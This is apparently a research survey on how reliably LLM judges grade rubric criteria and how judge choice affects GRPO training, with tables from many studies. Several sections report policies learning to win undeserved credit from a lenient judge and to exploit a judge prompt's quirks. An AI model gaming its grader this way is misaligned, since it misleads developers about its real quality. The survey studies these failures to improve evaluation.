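Checking an AI agent's work means reading much more text. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges on research reports averaging 7,100 tokens (word fragments) and full records of coding sessions averaging 49,400. Hired annotators and an internal team separately labelled all 2,458 items. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the items (kappa 0.81) and then rechecked the rest.

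| Balanced accuracy | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Human labellers, before the recheck | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

A 9-billion-parameter judge came within seven points of the best judge on the reports but trailed by almost 18 on the coding sessions. Performance depends on more than size, since Llama-3.1-8B, an older model of nearly the same size, scored close to chance on the reports. The high scores are also partly due to the choice of criteria, because the team had removed subjective and unverifiable ones. The physicians grading HealthBench used criteria that had not been filtered this way.

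The hardest criteria for research reports were about reasoning and facts. For coding, they were about using tools and following project rules. Judges often credited a criterion on partial evidence or added requirements it didn't contain. In one case, the criterion was that the assistant should not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to show a secret key but cited the hidden rule against doing so, and the judge credited the refusal.

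The errors of three strong judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding and lenient about reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient about coding and strict about factual and formatting details in reports. A copier who substitutes one strong judge for another may keep the same overall error rate but train the policy on different errors.

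A stronger judge can't always make up for missing information. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges, ranging from a 20-billion-parameter model to frontier models, on grading an agent's sequence of tool calls. A program supplied the reference scores, and people who checked 120 records agreed with 92.7% of its verdicts. On deliberately vague requests with no reference solution, all six judges agreed with the program between 77% and 82% of the time. Chain-of-thought reasoning added at most 0.3 points.

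### Calibration, step by step

Calibration starts with a labelled sample, ideally with two experts per item and a rule for settling disagreements. The experts should not see the judge's verdict, because it may sway them toward agreeing. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 person-hours for their labels. The developer then needs a standard for accepting the judge. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians grade the same answers and scored each physician against the other two. It accepted the judge if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval included their average.

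Next, the developer revises the judge prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on college chemistry answers, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Adding five graded examples to the prompt raised the judge's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 verdicts. The change corrected 54 verdicts and made 32 correct ones wrong. A small classifier trained on the human grades had reached 86.8%.

A prompt tuned for one judge can make another worse. When Peng and colleagues told judges to require explicit and complete satisfaction of each criterion, Qwen3.5-27B gained 11.8 points on coding sessions and Kimi K2.6 lost 9.2. They ran this test on a fifth of the benchmark, so the sizes are rough. But because the effects went in opposite directions, anyone who uses a calibrated prompt with a different judge risks getting worse results.

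Human labels are essential for calibration. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 clarified three sets of grading guidelines without human labels to check against. Five judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people than before.

Thresholds come next. A developer can ask the judge the same question five times and choose how many "met" votes a criterion needs. Suppose that each vote credits a met criterion with probability 0.9 and an unmet one with probability 0.3, independently of the other votes:

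| Votes required | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 1% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | under 1% | 41% |

The labelled sample shows which row suits the task. Real gains are smaller because a judge's votes are far from independent. In Peng and colleagues' tests, most of the benefit of majority voting came within three to five votes, and more votes can't fix an error the judge makes every time.

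The last step corrects the average for known error rates by subtracting the false positive rate from the share of credited answers and dividing by $J$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the running example of a judge with 30% false positives and 10% false negatives, which makes $J$ 0.6. If 40 of 100 answers meet a criterion, this judge on average credits 36 of them, plus 18 of the other 60, so it reports 54%. The correction gives (0.54 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.40, the true share. But it doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong, and 22 of the 100 still are, including a third of the credits.

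### Why a corrected average does little for training

For evaluation, the corrected average is often enough. Lee and colleagues tried the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, and it reduced the bias in win rates for all six models tested. But with the error rates above and a judge that credits 30% of answers, it takes about 200 human labels to get a 95% confidence interval narrower than 0.1. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they examined gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone would have given.

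With few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalog. For one catalog, the false positive rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The study's judge also made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but the overall rate was off by only four percentage points because these errors partly offset each other.

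GRPO compares the answers in each group, so it depends on the individual verdicts. For a rubric with one criterion, the correction doesn't affect training, because it only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO's normalization cancels both changes.

With several criteria, the correction changes their relative influence on the reward. In the earlier example, a five-point criterion with a $J$ of 0.4 counted for less than a three-point criterion with a $J$ of 0.9. Dividing each weight by its $J$ gives weights of 12.5 and 3.3, which restores the intended five-to-three ratio in the expected reward. But every wrong verdict on the first criterion then moves the score by 12.5 points instead of 5, so the noise grows along with the signal. Better prompts, better judges and well-chosen thresholds help training more because they change the verdicts themselves.

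In *JHealthBench-L*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored conversations 0.087 too low on average. Adding 0.087 to every score would remove that bias, but the scores would still be off by at least 0.10 on average. Some of the remaining error might be common to all answers to the same prompt, and that part would cancel within a GRPO group. The data include only one graded answer per conversation, so they can't show how large that part is.

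A judge's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that Mistral Large, judging biology answers, had a $J$ of 0.38 for those by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for those by Gemma 3 12B. The differences were smaller on mathematics questions. In one biology comparison, applying shared error rates to both models made the better one appear worse with high confidence. A policy in training keeps changing, so error rates measured on its early answers may not hold for later ones.

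## Tests that change one thing and watch the judge's verdict

Experimenters can find some of a judge's faults without expert labels. They can keep an answer fixed and change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the judge prompt. If a yes-or-no verdict then changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. They can also change something that should matter, such as the criterion, and count how often the verdict stays the same.

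### Asking the same question twice

A judge can change its verdict even when its instructions stay the same, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times per pair, at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict. Most of the disagreement came from about half of the questions, where the rate was 23.6%. At temperature 0, which removes the deliberate randomness, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the disagreement may be due to the order of the two answers rather than chance, because Yagubyan also shuffled that order between trials.

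The judges also rated each answer separately from 1 to 10, much as a judge does under implicit aggregation. Repeated ratings of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average ratings of the two answers in a pair differed by 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. If the noise is roughly Gaussian, a single rating of each answer would put them in the same order as their averages about 59% to 66% of the time. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, but the answers that one policy writes to one prompt are often similar too.

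Repeating a comparison makes the verdict more reliable, but the number of judge calls rises quickly. A single comparison matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time, three reached 90%, and it took eleven to reach 95%. If criterion verdicts needed the same number, a group of 16 answers with an average rubric would take 1,320 judge calls instead of 120.

### Rewording the judge prompt

Yagubyan also wrote a second prompt that asked for the same comparison in different words, and ran both prompts 20 times on each of 10 questions with each of two judges. The majority preference changed in 5 of the 20 pairings of judge and question. By the study's figures, a majority of 20 trials differs from the 50-trial majority about 3% of the time, so two such majorities would disagree about 6% of the time. Chance would therefore explain about one of the five changes. But the second prompt also added step-by-step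 instructions, so the wording wasn't the only difference.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separate the effect of wording from randomness more carefully in *JudgeSense*. They had each of 25 judges grade 880 items four times, twice under each of two wordings. One pair of wordings was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both with a request for a yes or no. They measured the effect of rewording as how far agreement between the two wordings fell below the judge's agreement with itself on a single wording. They left out results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time, because rewording can lower an erratic judge's agreement only a little, which makes the judge look misleadingly stable.

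| What the judge decides | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|
| Whether a statement is correct (yes or no) | 5.7 points |
| Which of two answers is better | 4.5 points |
| Which of two passages is more relevant | 3.4 points |
| How coherent a summary is (1 to 5) | 18.1 points |
| The same coherence ratings, reduced to high or low | 7.4 points |

Most of the instability on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which lets ratings vary more. When the team treated models from the same vendor as related rather than independent evidence, only the results for factual correctness and coherence clearly exceeded two points, the smallest loss it considers meaningful.

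This favors explicit aggregation, where every verdict is a yes or no, over a single rating for the whole rubric. But the wording of the judge prompt can still affect scores. If rubric verdicts behaved like the factual questions, rewording the prompt would change about 7 of the 120 verdicts in a group of 16 answers. If those changes were independent, about 6 of the 16 answers would get a different score.

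Judges varied widely. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points and Llama 3 8B lost 33.2, though size didn't predict stability among three Qwen3 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its own coherence ratings 99.8% of the time when Bellibatlu and colleagues called it directly, but only 68.4% of the time when they ran it through an agent harness (software that lets a model work as an agent), which sent it items in batches of fifty. So someone who copies a rubric can use the right model and prompt and still get different scores.

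Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested heavier rewording. They wrote four new versions of established judge prompts, changing details such as the role given to the judge and the phrasing of the output instructions. Human annotators largely agreed that the versions described the same task. With the temperature close to zero, agreement between repeated runs of one prompt was 0.89, measured by kappa. Across the five wordings, kappa averaged 0.40 in the paper's main table, though its text gives 0.24. People given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

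Yet no wording was reliably better than the others. On the three datasets with public human scores, the best wording's correlation with those scores was at most 0.02 higher than the original's. The effect on model rankings varied by task. When the judge compared four models on factual questions, 43.3% of rank positions changed between wordings, but none did on one dialogue test.

The layout of a scoring scale has similar effects. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the descriptions of the five score levels but changed their order or their labels, with the judges at temperature 0. The table shows two of their five judges on one benchmark, with the rank correlation between each judge's scores and human scores:

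| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o: scores changed | GPT-4o: correlation | Qwen3-8B: scores changed | Qwen3-8B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.567 | | 0.509 |
| Levels listed from 5 down to 1 | 23.6% | 0.584 | 46.2% | 0.522 |
| Levels in random order | 22.6% | 0.595 | 34.9% | 0.483 |
| Letters instead of numbers | 18.2% | 0.563 | 30.5% | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.575 | 33.0% | 0.481 |

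Listing the levels in reverse changed almost half of Qwen3-8B's scores and slightly raised their correlation with human scores. For GPT-4o, adding a reference answer had a larger effect than any of these changes. A reference labelled with the top score changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores and brought them closer to human scores. When the reference was labelled with a lower score, some judges, including DeepSeek-V3, tended to give the new answer a similar score. Someone who copies the rubric and has the reference answers therefore still needs to know whether the original judge was given them, and with what score labels.

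In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a more reassuring result. When they dropped the list of valid scores from a prompt for rating summaries, about 30% of scores moved by a point. But 439 of 495 ratings by Gemini 2.5 Pro (88.7%) either matched the human score under both prompts or missed it under both. This measure can understate the change, because it counts a rating that misses under both prompts as unchanged even if the two wrong scores differ.

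These findings are compatible. Rewording changes many individual scores but rarely makes them better or worse on average, so a correlation over hundreds of items stays almost the same. That stability is enough for many evaluations, but not for GRPO, which depends on the individual scores.

### Reversing the criterion

A judge that never changed its verdict would look perfect in all of these tests, so it also helps to test whether verdicts change when they should. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 HealthBench conversations and answers from two models, Gemma and Llama. Mistral-7B rewrote a criterion for each conversation to mean the opposite, and a Qwen2.5-7B judge graded the same answer against both versions. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of pairs for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's.

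These figures probably exaggerate the problem. In most of the remaining pairs (82.4% of all pairs for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama), the judge marked both the criterion and its opposite as unmet. That can be correct. In the bicarbonate example, an answer that never states a dose fails both "recommends about 150 mEq" and "recommends far more than 150 mEq". The team checked the reversed criteria by hand, but an answer can still fail two criteria with opposite meanings.

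The companion experiment is easier to interpret. For each of 493 criteria, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and another meant to violate it. The judge credited only the first answer in 37.7% of pairs, credited only the second in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Overall, it credited 59.4% of the answers written to meet the criterion and 39.6% of those written to violate it. Its $J$ was therefore about 0.20, which means its verdicts did respond to the answers, but only weakly.

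Some of the errors may come from Mistral-7B rather than the judge. It is a small model and may have written answers that didn't follow its instructions, although the team inspected these too. The paper also lists a temperature of 1.0 for all model queries, so some verdicts would have changed if the same query had been run again.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a text classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, and it did clearly better than chance. This may be partly because some criteria are harder to meet than others. But the classifier would also beat chance if the judge reacted to a criterion's phrasing instead of checking the answer.

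With a judge this weak, much of a good rubric would have no effect on the reward. The result can't be extended to current judges, though, because Qwen2.5-7B is an old and small model. The slightly larger Qwen3.5-9B had a $J$ of 0.76 on the research reports of Peng and colleagues. The items were different, so the gap only roughly indicates how much small judges have improved.

### Length, position and family

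Judges often favor longer answers, but so do people. In the human votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues used, annotators chose the longer answer in about 70% of usable comparisons, and longer answers often do contain more. Pairing answers with the wrong questions is one way to separate length from content. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical study by Alvarez-Arenas and others that did this, and some judges still gave long answers high scores. Specific criteria should limit the problem, since irrelevant text doesn't satisfy a criterion that requires a dose. But any remaining length bias can still matter, because GRPO's normalization can magnify small differences in score.

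Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first, seems smaller in recent judges than its reputation suggests. In *JudgeSense*, which showed each pair in both orders, no judge chose the first answer more than 60% of the time on either comparison task, and the medians were 51.8% and 50.4%. Yagubyan did find that GPT-4o-mini favored answer A on 21 of 29 questions. The paper describes A as the answer shown first, but it also uses A to label the answers GPT-4o-mini wrote, so the judge may have been favoring its own answers. Either way, position matters little for rubric rewards, because the judge normally grades one answer at a time.

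Judges' preference for their own answers is harder to avoid. Ansari and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. To control for quality, the team compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The preference appeared with and without a rubric, and it shrank slightly when the judges were told which model wrote each answer.

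That rubric listed broad qualities such as accuracy and completeness. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested separate yes-or-no criteria. They divided a judge's false positive rate on its own answers by its rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio above 1 means the judge wrongly passes its own answers more often than the others, and a ratio below 1 means it does so less often. On HealthBench the ratio was 1.54 for GPT-5, 1.12 for the largest Qwen3 model, 0.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick. The verdicts treated as correct on HealthBench came from a majority vote of five judges, so they are only approximate.

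Objective criteria didn't remove the effect. On programming problems, where real tests supplied the correct verdicts, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20. But GPT-5 got 97% of its verdicts right, so the ratio compares two small error rates and makes the effect sound worse than it is. On simple formatting instructions, most judges had ratios only slightly above 1.

Judges favored their own model's answers most when comparing two answers. The preference was weaker when they graded one answer at a time, and about the same whether they scored separate criteria or gave a single direct score. Grading answers one at a time may therefore reduce the preference more than the criteria do. Having five judges from different model families vote reduced it further but didn't eliminate it.

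In training, all the answers in a GRPO group come from the same policy, so a bonus given equally to all of them cancels, but extra false positives don't, because they go only to answers that fail a criterion. A judge with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives on other models' answers has a $J$ of 0.70. A ratio of 1.54 would raise its false positives on its own answers to about 31% and lower $J$ to 0.59, if the false negatives stayed the same. A developer that trains a model with a judge from the same family may therefore get a weaker signal than a copier who uses that judge on an unrelated policy.

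### What the judge prompt adds

Someone copying a rubric needs the original judge prompt word for word mainly to reproduce its scores, which also requires the same model, settings and software. If they just want good verdicts, they can probably do about as well with their own wording. In the tests by Subasic and colleagues, the original prompts ranked third or fourth out of five in agreement with people, by tiny margins.

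Most of the rewordings were meant to leave the instructions themselves unchanged, so we can't learn much from them about how much the instructions matter. Having the judge grade one criterion at a time and reason first made a large difference in the tests by Pan and colleagues, but most engineers would think of doing that themselves. The rules for borderline cases, such as how Mahmoud and colleagues treat a criterion that is only partly met, are harder to guess and are probably the most valuable part of a private judge prompt.

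Even so, someone who obtained a leaked prompt would not get its calibration. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* that a restructured prompt is in effect a new measuring instrument and needs its own reliability check. The same surely applies to an old prompt used with a new judge model, since Peng and colleagues found that an instruction that helps one judge can hurt another.

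Tests on fixed answers can't show how much these effects matter in training. Most of these studies report changes across a whole dataset, which doesn't distinguish a rewording that lowers every score in a group equally, and so cancels out in training, from one that reorders the group. Yagubyan's comparisons come closest because they compare two answers to the same question, but they cover only ten questions. Fixed answers also don't adapt to the judge, so a test can show that a judge overrates long answers, but only a training run can show whether the policy learns to write them.

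The effect of a judge prompt's wording also lasts longer than run-to-run noise. The noise changes each time the judge grades, so much of it averages out over thousands of training steps. But a developer usually keeps one judge prompt for the whole run, so any quirk in how the judge interprets that prompt persists, and the policy has time to learn to exploit it.

Using several wordings would make such quirks less persistent. When Subasic and colleagues averaged a judge's scores over five wordings, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.42–0.49 to 0.54–0.55. They didn't compare this with using one wording five times, so part of the gain may come from repetition alone.

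## Training runs with the same rubric and different judges

One can measure a judge's contribution directly by training the same policy on the same rubrics several times and changing only the judge. At least four groups have done this. Mahmoud and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found that the judge made a large difference, while Gunjal and colleagues and Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, found a small one. These findings seem to conflict much less when one compares the differences between judges with the policies' overall gains from training.

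### A weak judge against a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from a public collection called RubricHub. In each domain, GPT-4o-mini judged one run and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged the other. The judge prompt and all training settings were the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, checked the results.

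They picked these two judges by comparing several candidates with the panel's majority verdict on answers the policy wrote before training:

| Judge | Agreement: medicine | Agreement: science | False positives: medicine | False positives: science | False negatives: medicine | False negatives: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
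| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The error columns are shares of all verdicts, so converting them to Youden's index $J$ requires the share of criteria that were met. The panel found that the untrained model's answers met about 29% of the medical criteria by weight. Using that figure, GPT-4o-mini credits about 15% of unmet criteria and rejects about 23% of met ones, for a $J$ of roughly 0.62. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates are about 7% and 11%, for a $J$ of roughly 0.82. If the errors were random, the weaker judge would only slow training under the theory of Rad and colleagues, because its $J$ is well above zero.

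HealthBench scores from the two medical runs show something worse than slower training. GPT-4.1 graded both policies on the same 1,000 conversations:

| Training step | Judge: GPT-4o-mini | Judge: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. The improvement was 62% of the improvement with the strong judge at the last step, and 75% when each run is measured at its peak. A developer using GPT-4o-mini would have had trouble knowing when to stop, because GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising almost to the end of the run.

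To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at newly credited criteria, meaning those the training judge credits now but did not credit 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, U_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

$N_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ is newly credited, $U_k$ is 1 if all three panel judges mark it as unmet, and the sums run over 300 test prompts. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Because a credit is cleared if even one panel judge accepts it, the true rates are probably higher.

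By the same rough conversion, the table of candidates implies that about 31% of the medical credits GPT-4o-mini gave the untrained model were wrong, compared with about 16% of those GPT-OSS-120B gave. So the strong judge's new credits were about as reliable as a test on fixed answers would have predicted, but the weak judge's were much less reliable than that and got worse as training went on.

The wrong credits described earlier fall into three broader types: 36.0% were for meeting only part of a criterion, 34.6% for something the answer left unsaid, and 29.4% for a related idea or just the right topic. These shares hardly changed during training, so the policy got more of the same kinds of undeserved credit rather than new kinds.

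Comparing the judges with expert labels would have done little to predict this. On about 3,200 medical verdicts, GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 against physicians' labels was 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B's was 80.2, about level with the panel's own members. The judges were about four points apart on these fixed answers, but the policy's gains differed by more than a third depending on the training judge.

### A stopping signal that needs no judge

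The frontier panel is too expensive for many developers to run at every checkpoint. As a substitute, Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubric. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each prompt. Then they compute how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric in view:

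$$\Delta = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, rubric})$$

They average this per token and over all the answers. The result is normally negative and approaches zero as the answers the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it would write with the rubric in its prompt.

Within each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The medical run was also repeated under GPT-4o-mini with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Across the three sizes, stopping where the gap was closest to zero would have lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13 points out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping where the training judge's score was highest.

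This is useful to someone who has copied a rubric and can only use a weak judge. But it only finds the peak of a run, and the peak was lower with the weak judge. The same experiment shows how much of the rubric the model failed to learn in training. With the rubric in its instructions, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical criteria by the panel's verdicts. The policy trained under GPT-4o-mini never scored above 0.38 without the rubric in its instructions.

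### What a better judge does not fix

Even the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B did badly when judged without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare its medical answers with those of the untrained model on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

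On a 1-to-7 scale, the rubric-free judges rated the trained model 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness. The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics encouraged this, since 90.2% of their weight was for including something and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other faults.

Training with the same rubric lowered overall quality less when the judge was GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini. The drop was 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. Quality still fell with the better judge, so the rubric caused some of the damage.

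The 78.4% also depends on the rubric-free judge prompt, which included an instruction to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That instruction is sensible, but it favors the untrained model's style. On HealthBench's own questions, where the trained answers grew less, the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model on only 57% of the prompts where both comparisons had a clear winner.

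*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine with Qwen3-4B and three training seeds. It used two rubric-free judges. On medical pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94%. Both judges preferred the trained model on writing and dialogue. On science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in only 1% of pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%.

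In that study, the policy's score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The study attributes much of the drop to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for a missed emergency referral with several easy reminders. When the team kept the wording of every criterion but gave credit only when a response met all the criteria in a related group, the policy regained a third of the lost points. Anyone who copies a rubric can make that change without knowing about the original judge.

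### Five judges and one rating

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical and science rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. They used implicit aggregation, but without weights or importance labels, and the judges gave no explanation for their ratings. Training was short, at 100 steps of eight prompts with eight answers each. GPT-4o-mini then graded the policies on HealthBench's 3,931 English conversations. Because GPT-4o-mini was also one of the training judges, the team had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different family, regrade most of the same answers:

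| Training judge | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.257 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |

The best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst. The 95% intervals extend about 0.01 on either side, but they only account for the choice of test prompts, not for random variation between training runs.

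The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in the runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, scored highest here, virtually tied with the one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under a different grader, the DeepSeek policy led by more than two points. A policy trained with the more expensive GPT-4o dropped even further than the GPT-4o-mini policy, from 0.335 to 0.285. Policies trained with an OpenAI judge seem to have partly learned what an OpenAI grader scores highly. The overall spread between judges stayed about the same under the new grader, though.

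The science test was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions graded with an answer key rather than by a judge. Averaged over five training seeds, accuracy ranged from 34.5% to 40.6% depending on the training judge. But this test used only half of the questions, with the answer choices in one fixed order. When the team tested one policy per judge on all 198 questions, with the choices shuffled ten ways, accuracy ranged only from 36.1% to 38.4%, and the untrained model got 37.0%. DeepSeek's policy, the worst in the first test, came within half a percentage point of the best. The science results are therefore weak evidence that the judge matters.

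### When two judges are better than one

Policies trained with different judges had different strengths on HealthBench. For example, the policy trained with DeepSeek did best on emergency referrals and on asking for missing context, while the one trained with GPT-4o-mini did best on expressing uncertainty and on data tasks. This suggested combining judges, but a simple average of DeepSeek's and Gemini's ratings gave 0.307, between the scores for DeepSeek alone (0.338) and Gemini alone (0.296).

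Liu and colleagues got more from two other techniques. One weights each judge by its confidence. The training code reads the probabilities a judge assigns to the ratings from 1 to 5, rather than the single rating it prints. From these it computes the judge's average rating and variance, and it weights the judge by $1/(1+\text{variance})$. Suppose one judge puts 90% on a 4 and 10% on a 5, while the other puts 50% each on 1 and 5. Their average ratings are 4.1 and 3.0, and their weights are 0.92 and 0.20. The combined rating is 3.9, which is closer to the confident judge's rating than the plain average of 3.55.

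The other technique ignores answers on which the judges clearly disagree. If their ratings differ by more than 30% of the scale, the code replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the remaining answers in its group. The answer's advantage is then zero, so it has no influence on training.

| Judges and method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
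| Gemini and DeepSeek, average, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

The best combination of judges still scored higher under GLM-5.3-Flash, at 0.355 against 0.332 for the best single judge. Its judge fees cost $4.46, compared with $18.42 for GPT-4o alone. It had no significant advantage on GPQA Diamond.

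Dropping answers on which the judges disagree probably helps because disagreement tends to indicate an error by one judge. In four later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the rule removed about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of them. One of these answers argued that overriding a child's refusal to donate bone marrow could be justified, although an essential criterion required a clear statement that the refusal should not be overridden. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. So DeepSeek mostly served to catch answers that GPT-4o-mini had rated too leniently. If both judges were lenient about the same things, they would agree on such answers and the rule would keep them.

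However, the filter alone isn't enough. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and DeepSeek only detected disagreements, the score was 0.342, hardly better than with GPT-4o-mini alone.

The results of the team's search for the best threshold suggest that chance could explain the differences between the five judges. On a smaller test, the plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.314 with no answers dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5% dropped, and 0.301 with 9% dropped. It's hard to see why dropping 2% of answers would lower the score by four points when dropping 5% raises it by almost two. More likely, training runs differ by several points through chance alone. The whole spread between the five judges is about four points.

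### Runs in which the judge seemed to matter little

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with judges of different sizes, with and without the rubric. Like Liu and colleagues, they asked the judge for a single rating:

| Training judge | Policy score with rubric | Policy score without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.279 | 0.253 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.262 | 0.254 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.250 | 0.249 |
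| Qwen 7B | 0.267 | 0.220 |

They conclude that rubrics make the result depend less on the judge's size, since the scores range from 0.250 to 0.279 with rubrics and from 0.220 to 0.254 without. But the range narrows only from 3.4 points to 2.9, and only because of the 7B judge. Among the other three judges, the rubric widened the range from 0.5 points to 2.9. The table does suggest that a rubric helps the weakest judge most, by 4.7 points here. With the rubric, the 7B judge also beat the 14B and 32B ones, but that is more likely luck than a real advantage.

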